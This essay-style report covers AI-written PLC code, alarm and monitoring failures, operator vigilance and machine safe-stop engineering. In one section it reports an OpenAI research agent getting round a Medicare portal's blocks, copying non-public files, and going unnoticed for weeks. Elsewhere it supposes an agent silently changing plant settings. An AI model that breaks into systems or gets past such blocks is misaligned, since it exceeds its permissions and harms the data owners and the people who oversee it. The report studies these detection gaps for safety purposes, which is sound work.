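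*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant built by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The assistant has four levels of access: it can give advice, write code, compile the code (translate it into a form the PLC can run), and load it into the PLC. The engineer has to start the compilation and confirm the loading. In the demonstration, an engineer asked for a sequence of coloured metal discs, and the assistant wrote a program for a small sorting machine, which then carried out the sequence. Kersting and Benndorf had to tell the model where the disc magazines stood and which way the belt ran, because the plant's signal list did not include this information. They have not yet published a quantitative test. According to their comparison of similar systems, an engineering copilot from Siemens and a research system for ABB controllers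 can also load programs.

With a confirmation step, someone always knows that a new program is running, but the review determines whether that person knows what it will do. Two tests from October 2026 suggest that the usual quick checks are weak.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, had eight language models write PLC programs for 301 tasks, using four methods. About 84% of the 9,632 programs compiled, but only 72% behaved correctly. The researchers compared each program's outputs with a reference program's after every scan, or pass through the PLC's cycle. One program was supposed to shift four stored bits by one place, as a PLC might do to track parts on a conveyor. It overwrote the old values too early, so its outputs were wrong in scans 12 and 13. A reset in scan 14 corrected the outputs.

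Errors like this are easy to miss. For 157 faulty programs, checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of the failures, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. SCADA systems poll far less often. If a PLC scans every 10 milliseconds, two bad scans last 20 milliseconds, and a system that polls every 5 seconds has about a 1 in 250 chance of catching them. The operator is more likely to see the consequence, such as a part in the wrong bin.

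*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran AI-written programs in simulated plants, where commands affected virtual grippers, lifts and workpieces. A typical mistake was to close a gripper, wait a fixed time and raise the lift without checking that the gripper was holding anything. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task in 84% of easy cases but only 24.5% of hard cases, where separate jobs compete for the same equipment. It also broke a safety rule in about 65% of the hard motion-control cases that ran and about 32% of the hard material-handling cases. None of the other five models did better on hard cases. The simulated plants have not been validated against real machines, and newer models may score higher, so these percentages don't predict results in a factory. The drop from easy to hard cases is still large enough to take seriously, because jobs in a real plant normally share equipment.

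Adding automatic verification did not reliably help in these tests. One system wrote both a program and the properties the program had to satisfy, and the program passed. But in the simulated plant, the program waited forever. It would release a workpiece only after the receiver confirmed that it had the piece, and the receiver could not confirm that until the program released it. The system had misinterpreted the sensor signal and included the same error in both the program and the properties.

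An agent that writes the control code, the tests and the operator screen could repeat this on a larger scale. If it assumes that the clamp is shut once the command to shut it has been sent, the PLC may start milling too early, the test may pass and the screen may show a closed clamp. Nobody has reported this of the Siemens product, and an engineer who knows the machine might well catch the error in review. But that review is the only check that doesn't depend on the agent's assumption, and it takes place before production starts. After that, someone would have to look at the clamp or measure a bracket to notice the error.

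### Twelve weeks from action to awareness

The clearest example of how long an AI agent's action can go unnoticed comes from outside the factory. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

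Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fairly exact timeline, based on documents the Australian government later gave to parliament. After failing to get the data it was looking for from another health agency, the agent entered the Medicare portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address that normally receives security tips from the public. Staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox the next afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

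The people responsible for the agent therefore did not know about the intrusion for nearly eight weeks, and the people responsible for the portal did not know for twelve. Neither organisation's systems raised a timely alarm. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "found a way around those blocks". *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he wanted the investigation to examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

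OpenAI has since shortened the delay. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that, according to Kwon, this allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. The earlier delay therefore came more from late review of the records than from missing records.

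A factory would probably notice unwanted production within twelve weeks. A cell that milled 400 unordered brackets a night would soon use up the aluminium stock and fill the floor with brackets. A changed setting is harder to notice because it produces no extra parts. If an agent lowered the clamping pressure slightly and the parts still passed inspection, it would not be surprising for the change to go unnoticed for twelve weeks.

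None of these cases shows an AI agent acting without authorisation on industrial equipment. Joo and Kim's agents had permission to work on their plant, and the OpenAI agent entered a website. It is unknown whether this has happened elsewhere, and the lack of reports is weak evidence that it has not. An agent could have altered a plant's settings this summer without anyone having read the log yet. Jose and Thomas note that OpenAI disclosed several incidents involving its agents well after they occurred, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also reported agents accessing outside systems.

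## How people find out what machines are doing: alarms, records and attention

A night operator at a large plant cannot look at every reading, so software selects the ones that need her attention. When a fault occurs, a sensor normally takes a measurement, software compares it with a threshold, an alarm sounds, a screen shows the details, she responds, and a log records what happened. If an early step fails, the later ones may still appear to work, and she will have no sign that anything is missing.

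### From a sensor to an operator

Suppose a seal leaks in the bracket cell and the clamp pressure falls to 49 bar, below its lower limit of 50. The SCADA system sounds an alarm, and the operator finds the clamp on her screen and stops the mill. The log records the times of the alarm and her response.

Engineers use the word "alarm" more narrowly than most people do. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) explains ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm systems in process plants, under which every alarm must require a timely response from the operator. Events that require no response from her belong in the log. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds that the alarm threshold must leave her enough time to act. If brackets start to slip 20 seconds after the pressure falls below 50 bar, and she needs a minute to stop the mill,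 an alarm at 50 bar comes too late. The engineers would have to raise the threshold or have the PLC stop the mill automatically.

If the pressure hovered around 50 bar, the alarm would sound and clear repeatedly all night. To prevent this, engineers add a deadband (a margin by which the reading must recover before the alarm clears) and a delay. For pressure, ISA-18.2 suggests starting with a deadband of 2% of the sensor's range and a delay of 15 seconds. On a 0–100 bar sensor, an alarm that sounds below 50 bar would then clear only above 52. Siemens cites research in which delays, combined with other configuration changes, reduced the number of alarms by 45% to 90%. But with a 15-second delay, the clamp could lose pressure for ten seconds on every bracket without ever triggering an alarm.

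### The Buncefield explosion

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded. No AI was involved. The depot had ordinary gauges, alarms and switches, and people were on duty in the control room. The fullest official account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the Competent Authority (HSE and the Environment Agency), which investigated the disaster.

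At 18:50 on the Saturday, petrol began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge measured the level and sent it to a screen in the control room. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the screen kept showing the same level while the tank filled. The tank had three alarms, set at successive heights, but all three used the reading from that gauge, so none could sound. The supervisors were used to relying on the alarms, and nothing prompted them to look at the tank.

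A separate switch near the top of the tank should have sounded a final alarm and closed the pipeline valves. It also failed, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. Members of the public and tanker drivers waiting to load noticed a cloud of white vapour and alerted the staff. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. This started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and five-day fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody.

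The control room had shown a false level for two and a half hours before the tank overflowed. Production was unmonitored in the strict sense, even though the plant was staffed. People outside the control room discovered the overflow when they saw the vapour.

The switch had failed because nothing held its test lever in the working position. A padlock was needed to do this, but the manufacturer had not made that clear. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. Periodic testing could therefore disable the switch, because each test left the lever either in the inoperable position or free to fall into it.

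The later steps also had faults. The gauging system had one screen, which could fully show only one tank at a time, and that night the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. Several supervisors did not know that the red emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected. To stop the pipeline that was filling the tank, supervisors would have had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site.

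The records had not helped either, because supervisors did not log the gauge's faults consistently. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August, but none of these failures reached the electronic defects log, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called the contractor. Each shift dealt only with the immediate fault, so nobody asked why the gauge kept sticking.

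Comparing the tank's level with the rate of filling could have exposed the false reading. A delivery of 550 cubic metres an hour adds about 9% of the tank's capacity every hour, so the level should not stay flat unless petrol is leaving equally fast. But the supervisors could not see the flow rate in that pipeline, and shortly before the explosion it rose to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the level did not fit the filling data. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes a similar function that was already installed, which let an operator enter the movement he expected in a tank and warned him if the level moved differently. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

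### How many alarms one person can handle

No alarm sounded at Buncefield, but in other accidents so many sounded that operators stopped paying attention. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes an Australian gas plant where explosions killed two people in 1998. Its control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, and operators routinely ignored them. During one incident it received 8,500, about 12 a minute. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the 1994 explosion.

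Siemens reproduces the limits that ISA-18.2 sets on the average alarm load. Six alarms an hour for each operator are very likely to be acceptable, and twelve are the most an operator can manage. No ten-minute period should contain more than ten alarms, a level that engineers call an alarm flood, and floods should take up less than 1% of the time. The Australian plant's ordinary load was 12 to 17 alarms an hour, not far above the limit, which suggests that operators can stop trusting an alarm system well before it floods.

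The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the target is one alarm every ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading recover. The centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, takes its figures from ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide. The figures apply to large process plants with a central control room, and other industries may need to adjust them. A machine shop with frequent short stops might reasonably use a different target.

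A few faulty or badly set alarms often account for most of the alarms operators receive. Siemens, which sells alarm software, reports that 10 to 20 measuring points can produce up to 80% of a plant's alarms. In many control rooms, over half of the alarms that stay lit concern motors that are simply not running. Engineers can correct these alarms one at a time. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a set period. This removes a distraction but leaves the screen incomplete, so the system has to list the hidden alarms.

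Even a well-designed alarm only helps if the person responds correctly. HSE's *Control systems* tells engineers to assume that an operator will typically fail to take the right action 1 time in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, they may be able to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100. Engineers can therefore credit such an alarm with only a modest reduction in risk, even when every sensor and screen works.

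### False alarms when faults are rare

A fixed threshold applies to a single reading. An anomaly detector is software that learns what normal operation looks like and flags departures from it, so it can detect unusual combinations of readings. For example, a clamp pressure of 58 bar and a slightly higher mill current than usual are each within limits, but together they might mean that a bracket is slipping.

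Because real faults are rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose a detector checks each of a plant's 200 machines every minute, for a total of 288,000 checks a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, operators will receive 288 false alarms a day. If one real fault occurs each day and the detector has a 95% chance of catching it, operators will receive an average of 0.95 real alarms a day, so only about 0.3% of all alarms will be real.

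This detector's 288 alarms a day average 12 an hour, which alone reaches the ISA-18.2 maximum for one operator, even though the supplier could truthfully call the detector 99.9% accurate. The operator would also learn from experience that almost all of its alarms are false. CISA advises plants to find out how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true ones, which is the comparison made here. A detection rate from trials with many staged faults does not provide it.

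Checking each machine once an hour would reduce false alarms to about five a day, and roughly one alarm in six would be real, but a fault could go unseen for an hour. Engineers could instead require three suspicious checks in a row before raising an alarm. Errors in successive checks are usually not independent, because a hot afternoon that makes a healthy machine look odd at 14:00 will still be hot at 14:02. False alarms would therefore be more frequent than the one in about ten years expected if errors were independent. The rule would also miss any fault that clears within two minutes.

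### Drift, and models that are confidently wrong

A learned controller needs its own monitoring because model drift can set in while the machine itself is working properly. CISA recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, setting limits for safe behaviour, and deciding in advance when the plant should switch back to a system without AI. Engineers can compare the model's current work with its training data at several points.

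Inputs are the quickest to compare with the training data. Suppose a learned vision model locates the aluminium blanks, and its training images had an average brightness of 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, with day-to-day variation of about 5. Engineers might set limits at 105 and 135, three times the usual variation on either side. If a new alloy is shinier and the average jumps to 150, they know the model is working with images unlike those it learned from. They don't yet know whether it is making mistakes, because it may still locate the shiny blanks correctly.

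They can also track the model's outputs. If the model used to correct the robot's position by 6 mm on average and now corrects it by 11 mm, either the blanks have moved or the model's behaviour has changed. For this, CISA suggests statistical process control, a long-established factory method that flags values outside their usual range.

Neither comparison can detect a change that leaves the data looking the same. If the new alloy is more slippery but no shinier, more brackets will slip while the images and corrections stay normal. The change will show up only in the results, which take time to collect. Suppose the share of slipped brackets rises from 1% to 3%, and an inspector measures 20 brackets each morning. She has an 18% chance of finding at least one bad bracket on a normal day and a 46% chance after the change. One bad bracket is therefore weak evidence of a change, and she may need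 a week or more of results to be reasonably sure of one.

A model's confidence is a poor substitute for inspection. Suppose a model sorts bracket blanks from hinge blanks, and a supplier delivers a third kind by mistake. Many such models divide 100% between the labels they were trained on, so this one might report "bracket" with 98% confidence. That figure means the image matches "bracket" much better than "hinge" by the model's measure, but it doesn't show that the training data included anything like this blank. Neuromeka's success estimate was similarly too high for its two loose cables.

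The process alarms would not go off, because they test whether physical quantities are within their limits. The robot grips the wrong blank properly, the clamp closes at 60 bar, and the mill's temperature and current are normal. A scale under the tray might catch the error if the wrong blank has a different weight, because the scale does not depend on the image.

### How much of their networks operators can see

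Nobody seems to have surveyed how often factories make the wrong thing without anyone noticing. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity surveys of how much of their operational technology (OT) networks companies can monitor and how soon they detect intruders. If a plant's staff cannot tell when an intruder changes a controller's settings, they would probably also struggle to tell when optimisation software does.

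*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports an annual survey by the SANS Institute, a US organisation that trains security staff. Of the 330 professionals who responded, only 13% said they had full visibility of an attack from the first break-in to its effect on equipment. Another 42% had partial visibility with major gaps, and 31% had little or none. About half used detection tools designed for OT. According to the SANS Institute, monitoring was strongest at level 3 of the Purdue model, where the manufacturing execution system sits, and dropped sharply at levels 2 and 1. Coverage is therefore weakest around the PLCs.

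In the following year's survey of almost 700 respondents, the proportion with full visibility was again 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that detection slowed, with organisations catching 49% of incidents within 24 hours in 2025 and 41% in 2026. Over the same period, the proportion of organisations reporting an incident rose from 22% to 34%.

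These figures are hard to interpret because a survey can count only the incidents that someone eventually found. If better tools uncover an intruder who has been there for months, the average detection time rises even though the plant is better monitored. The change may also partly reflect who answered the survey. In 2025, 13% of the organisations with incidents could not say how long detection had taken.

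Surveys by security companies also find that full visibility is rare. Fortinet found that 5% of organisations had full visibility of their OT systems in 2025 and 14% in 2026, according to Computertrends' *Kdy je více zaznamenaných útoků dobrou zprávou?*, a Czech trade report. About 23% could see only half of their systems. A Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 managers, covered in Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026), found that most could not see every device on their OT networks, although large operators ran an average of seven security tools. Old equipment was the most common obstacle. Both companies sell visibility tools and so benefit from such findings, but SANS reports similar results.

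*AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that SANS also asked about AI used for automation, optimisation or process control. Of the systems already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, and respondents weren't sure about another 26%. The AI supplier, the cloud host and the automation vendor may each know their own part of such a system, but no single party documents whether the whole can send commands. Some plants therefore have software that may be able to change a setpoint, and the people responsible do not know to look for it.

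### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Better visibility helps only if someone pays attention to what it shows. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which engineers still cite widely, explains why this is difficult. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator has less practice than before and has to step in when the situation is already unusual.

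Two of Bainbridge's points apply particularly well to learned controllers. First, an operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if it uses more information than she can follow or rules she doesn't know. At best she can judge whether the results look acceptable. Second, automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If the clamp's seal leaks slowly, the controller opens the valve a little further each day to keep the pressure at 60 bar. The operator sees a steady reading until the valve is fully open and the pressure suddenly falls. Displaying the valve position beside the pressure would reveal the trend.

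Experiments support the worry about attention. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, then grew only slightly worse over the rest of the two hours. Mackworth made the task dull on purpose, but watching a screen on which 200 machines run normally is also dull.

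*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a study in which participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught only about a third when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of the missed faults.

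People therefore missed faults mostly because they had steady automation and other duties at the same time, and a night operator usually has both. Faults occur much more often in the laboratory than in a well-run plant, so these percentages don't apply directly to plants. But because faults are rarer in a plant, the operator has even less reason to keep looking for them.

Having operators write down readings by hand is an old way to make them look at the numbers, but Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic logs avoid the copying, and the law requires some of them, but someone still has to read them. The next shift also has to be able to understand them. At Buncefield, the handover form was designed for only one of the three pipelines and recorded the situation at the end of the shift but not what had happened during it.

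The loss of practice that Bainbridge described also appears in the SANS data. In the 2026 survey, only 15% of respondents said that their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. All the security chiefs in a separate, smaller sample expected their plants to keep running through a complete failure of office IT. Exercises that include the plant's own operators could test these expectations, but the chiefs reported that only 58% of exercises require operators to take part.

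### How many machines one person can supervise

Unattended production saves money partly because one person can look after several machines. Robotics researchers estimate the number with a measure called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed in the early 2000s. It uses two times. Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it:

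fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neuromeka's motor cell needed someone every 12 to 15 minutes. With a neglect time of 12 minutes and an assumed 2 minutes for each visit, the fan-out, or number of machines one operator can tend, is 12 ÷ 2 + 1 = 7. After serving the first machine, the operator has 12 minutes before it needs her again, enough for six other visits.

Under this estimate, seven 2-minute visits fill the whole 14-minute round, so she has no time to take a break or read a log. If the interaction time rises by a minute because she has to work out what each machine has been doing, the fan-out falls from 7 to 5.

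Faults make this much worse. If the third machine jams and takes 10 minutes to repair beyond the normal visit, each of the other six waits 10 minutes longer than planned. Together they lose an hour of machine time, in addition to the repair. If each machine has a 5% chance of a fault in any round, about 30% of rounds will contain at least one fault, and just over 4% will contain two or more. An eight-hour shift has about 34 rounds, so she can expect two or more faults in the same round once or twice per shift.

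That calculation assumes the faults are independent. If the compressed air fails, all seven machines stop together. If she takes 5 minutes to inspect and restart each one, she doesn't reach the last for half an hour. A stopped machine is at least safe to leave for a while, but if the common cause is a bad software update, all the machines may keep running and make faulty parts while she works through them.

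The fan-out formula, which estimates how many machines one operator can supervise, assumes that the operator knows which machine needs attention. A cell that is milling the wrong bracket appears to need none, so the formula counts it as well supervised.

### What automated monitoring can add

Software can do much of the monitoring that people do badly. At five seconds each, the 288,000 daily checks in the earlier example would take a person 400 hours. Software can make them all without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and it can compare every reading with every other. In the SANS survey, dedicated OT detection platforms found 38% of the year's incidents, more than any other method.

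The most dependable methods are fairly simple. Siemens advises plants to compare the alarm settings in the running system with an approved master copy, so that a limit changed from 10.0 to 99.99 stands out. Comparing operating setpoints in the same way would reveal an optimiser's first small change to a clamp pressure, though a person would still have to decide whether the change is dangerous. CISA also recommends that logs identify an AI system separately from human users and other machines, which would show that person who or what made the change.

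Learned monitoring can find subtler problems, but it can also drift. CISA recommends updating models with new plant data to reduce false alarms. If engineers retrain an anomaly detector every month, and the clamp pressure falls slightly each month, the detector will eventually classify 55 bar as normal. To prevent this, they can also keep a fixed reference, the "known good state" that the same guidance recommends, and compare each new version of the detector with it.

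In a survey sponsored by two security companies (Nozomi Networks, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment*, 2026), 31.5% of respondents said they used AI for network monitoring and anomaly detection. Only 11.9% had formally identified which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. Without such a list, engineers cannot easily tell which decisions to monitor.

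A failed monitor can also look the same as a working monitor in a plant with no faults. Engineers deal with this partly by having the monitor send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, and raising an alarm if the signal stops. A heartbeat shows that the software is running, but not that it can still detect faults. To test that, someone has to introduce a harmless fault, such as a false pressure reading in a cell that is not producing, and check whether the alarm reaches the operator. The tester then has to confirm that the monitor is back in service, a step that staff at Buncefield missed because they did not know what the padlock was for.

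## How a machine is brought to a safe stop, and why some robots cannot simply be switched off

Engineers typically assume that a person will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. That is far too often when a robot arm could strike someone within a second. The functions that protect people therefore stop the machine automatically, and a person restarts it afterwards.

For most machines, a safe stop can end with cutting the power. Engineers understand this method well enough to calculate how rarely it fails. But it does not suit a robot that balances on two legs, because without power the robot falls over, possibly onto the person the stop is meant to protect.

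### Detection, evaluation and reaction

Suppose a cleaner walks through the light curtain of the bracket cell while the robot is moving. Safety engineers divide what happens next into detection, evaluation and reaction. The curtain detects a broken beam and switches off its output signal. A safety PLC evaluates the change and triggers a stop. It opens two contactors (heavy, electrically operated switches in the supply to the robot's motors), and the arm's brakes close.

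At every step, the loss of a signal stops the robot. The curtain sends its signal only while the beams are clear, so the safety PLC responds to a cut cable as it would to a person in the opening. The contactors stay closed only while the PLC energises them, so they open in a power cut. Most faults therefore cause an unnecessary stop, which reduces production slightly but doesn't injure anyone.

A network or radio link needs more protection, because a message can arrive late, twice or with errors. PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages, numbers each message, adds a checksum and runs a watchdog, which is a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the receiver goes to its safe state. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, likewise lists stopping when the correct signal no longer arrives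 as a basic requirement for machines with a wireless control device.

The watchdog's time limit is a compromise. With a limit of 50 ms, brief bursts of radio interference would stop the robot several times a night, but with a limit of two seconds, the robot could keep moving for that long after the link had failed.

An emergency stop button can use the same safety PLC and contactors, but it helps only if someone sees the danger and can reach the button. Engineers therefore treat it as a supplement to the light curtain, and it would probably not help in an unattended plant.

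### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

Siemens' *Safety Integrated* (2020), a reference manual, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the machine loses its power.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power at standstill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safety system cuts the power at once | Off |
| 1 | The drives slow the machine, then the safety system cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | The drives slow the machine and hold it still | On |

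If the robot is swinging a blank towards the mill, a category 0 stop leaves the brakes to halt the arm wherever it is. A category 1 stop lets the motors slow the arm first, which is gentler on the gearbox and the blank. Because the arm then depends on its drives for a moment longer, the safety system can monitor the slowing time or the speed and cut the power if the arm does not slow as planned.

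A Category 2 stop is useful where people often have to step in, such as when setting up a job. The motors stay on and hold the arm in position. In what Siemens calls a safe operational stop, a safety controller with two independent channels keeps checking that position and takes further action if the arm moves.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. For an ordinary arm, cutting the power is also the obvious fallback when a gentler stop fails. This works only because the unpowered arm is harmless. A heavy arm would sag if its motors lost power, so robot makers fit spring-loaded brakes that close when the power fails.

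### Restarting, and isolation for maintenance

Once the cleaner has walked through the light curtain, the beams are clear again, but she is standing beside the robot. The restart interlock therefore keeps the cell stopped until someone resets it, normally with a button outside the cell.

The button can fail too, or someone can tape it down to save time. The highest-grade safety systems therefore use a monitored start, which responds only to a change in the button's signal, so a button held down permanently has no effect. Siemens allows automatic restart only for guards that nobody can get behind, only after a hazard assessment, and never after an emergency stop.

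A reset shows that someone thought the cell was clear, but it does not make the robot safe to repair, because a colleague who can't see the technician behind the mill can press the reset button. Before maintenance, the technician should switch off the power supply, lock the switch with her own padlock and attach a tag with her name. Nobody can then restore the power until she removes the lock. Engineers call this procedure lockout/tagout.

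*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes three deaths involving robots that still had power and that nobody had locked out properly. One worker died after something unintentionally tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform moved. Another had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine began its next automatic cycle. A third was pulling debris from a driverless forklift when it started again and crushed the worker. The machines seem to have resumed ordinary work while a person was in the way, much like a cell that restarts when its air pressure returns.

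### How often robots kill and injure workers

Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety and health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States between 1992 and 2017, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 cases the robot made contact with the worker while moving under its own power, and 24 of the reports mention maintenance. Where specified, the maintenance was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs are quick, so a worker may be tempted to skip the lockout.

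The total depends on what counts as a robot. NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is about 50% more deaths over a shorter period. By either count, the United States had about two or three such deaths a year.

Injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) reports 77 robot accidents in the US safety regulator's severe-injury reports for 2015 to 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019.

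The most detailed recent injury figures are in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), which identified 1,076 injury claims. About 85% involved a week or less off work, and one claim involved death benefits. The annual number of claims fell by 51% over the period, although robots were becoming more common. Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped, but the data can't establish this because they don't include the number of hours people worked near robots. About a fifth of the claims came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a robot, which a safe stop can't prevent.

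These records contain almost no information about learned controllers. None of them extends past 2022, and Layne thought that most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots.

### How rarely a safety function fails

Engineers measure the reliability of a protective stop by its dangerous failure rate (PFHD), the average probability per hour that a safety function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected. This includes a contactor that stays closed when the safety PLC releases it, but not a needless stop.

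The rate for a single part often depends on how hard it works. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw whose contactor cuts the power when someone opens the door. If 10% of such contactors fail dangerously within 2 million cycles, the formula for the mean time to a dangerous failure is:

mean time to dangerous failure = 2,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × cycles per year)

If someone opens the door once a day, the result is about 54,800 years. If people open it once a minute for 16 hours a day, which Lundteigen admits is a bit unrealistic, it is 57 years. The contactor is the same in both cases, so a change in how a plant uses a machine may invalidate the safety calculation even if the equipment stays the same.

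A mean time of 57 years is about two dangerous failures per million hours. To improve on this, engineers put two contactors in series so that either can cut the power. If the contacts of one weld together, the other still stops the saw, so nobody notices that the saw now depends on a single contactor.

Diagnostic checks can detect this hidden fault. Each contactor has an extra contact that moves mechanically with the main ones and cannot close if a main contact has welded. The safety relay checks these extra contacts before every start and keeps the machine off if one is open when it should be closed. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such checks find, and it is at least 99% in the best systems.

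Redundancy also helps less if one cause, such as a power surge or a manufacturing defect, can disable both contactors. If 10% of dangerous failures affect both at once, the pair will fail at least a tenth as often as a single contactor, or about once in 570 years. That is at best ten times better than one contactor, but much worse than two independent ones with regular checks.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) cites the results for a complete emergency stop from an example that Siemens publishes for its customers. The emergency stop has a button, a safety PLC and two monitored contactors that perform a category 0 stop. The last column of the table converts each rate to years, at 8,760 hours a year.

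| Part of the stop | PFHD (per hour) | Average years per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 126,000 |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | about 22,800 |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | about 78,700 |
| Whole function | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | about 15,500 |

The failure rates are added together because the stop fails if any of its three parts fails. The safety PLC and its input and output modules account for about two-thirds of the total, so better contactors would hardly lower it.

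The 15,500-year figure means that if 15,500 plants each ran one such system for a year, about one of the systems would fail dangerously. It doesn't mean that any emergency stop will last that long. Even after a dangerous failure, someone would be hurt only if they needed the stop before anyone had found the fault.

Engineers sort these rates into performance levels (PL), from PL a for the least reliable functions to PL e for the most reliable. A parallel scale uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and SIL 3 corresponds to PL e. In Lundteigen's table, PL e covers rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one dangerous failure in roughly 1,100 to 11,400 years. The rate in the Siemens example is slightly below that range but still counts as PL e because there is no higher level. PL d allows up to one dangerous failure in 114 years.

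The required level depends on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. Lundteigen arrives at PL d for the circular saw. The blade could kill, and people must occasionally open the door to remove metal shavings, but they can see the blade and have room to step back.

These calculations look more precise than they are. The Siemens example also uses a second standard method, which gives the same equipment a total of 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 9,200 years. For the contactors alone, the two methods differ by a factor of five. Both totals are easily good enough, but the difference between 9,200 and 15,500 years probably means little.

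The rates also mainly cover random hardware failures. A technician who mounts the light curtain too low, or a programmer who connects the wrong input, creates a fault present from the first day. Failure data can't predict such mistakes, so standards deal with them through rules for design, review and testing. At Buncefield, the high-level switch failed because nobody had fitted a padlock, which a failure rate for the switch would not have included.

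### How far away the light curtain has to be

Even a perfectly reliable stop takes time, and a person keeps walking while the robot slows down. The curtain must therefore be far enough from the robot that the robot has stopped before the person reaches it. Ding and colleagues use this formula from ISO 13855, the standard on where to place safeguards:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance from the curtain to the hazard. K is the approach speed the standard assumes, 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm. T is the total time from when a beam is broken to when the machine stops moving. C allows for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain detects them. It equals 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

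If the robot arm in the bracket cell stops 0.4 seconds after someone breaks a beam, a person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 640 mm in that time. The curtain therefore has to stand at least 640 mm plus C from the arm's reach. With a curtain that detects objects of 30 mm, C is 128 mm and the minimum distance is about 770 mm. C is zero for a curtain that detects objects of 14 mm.

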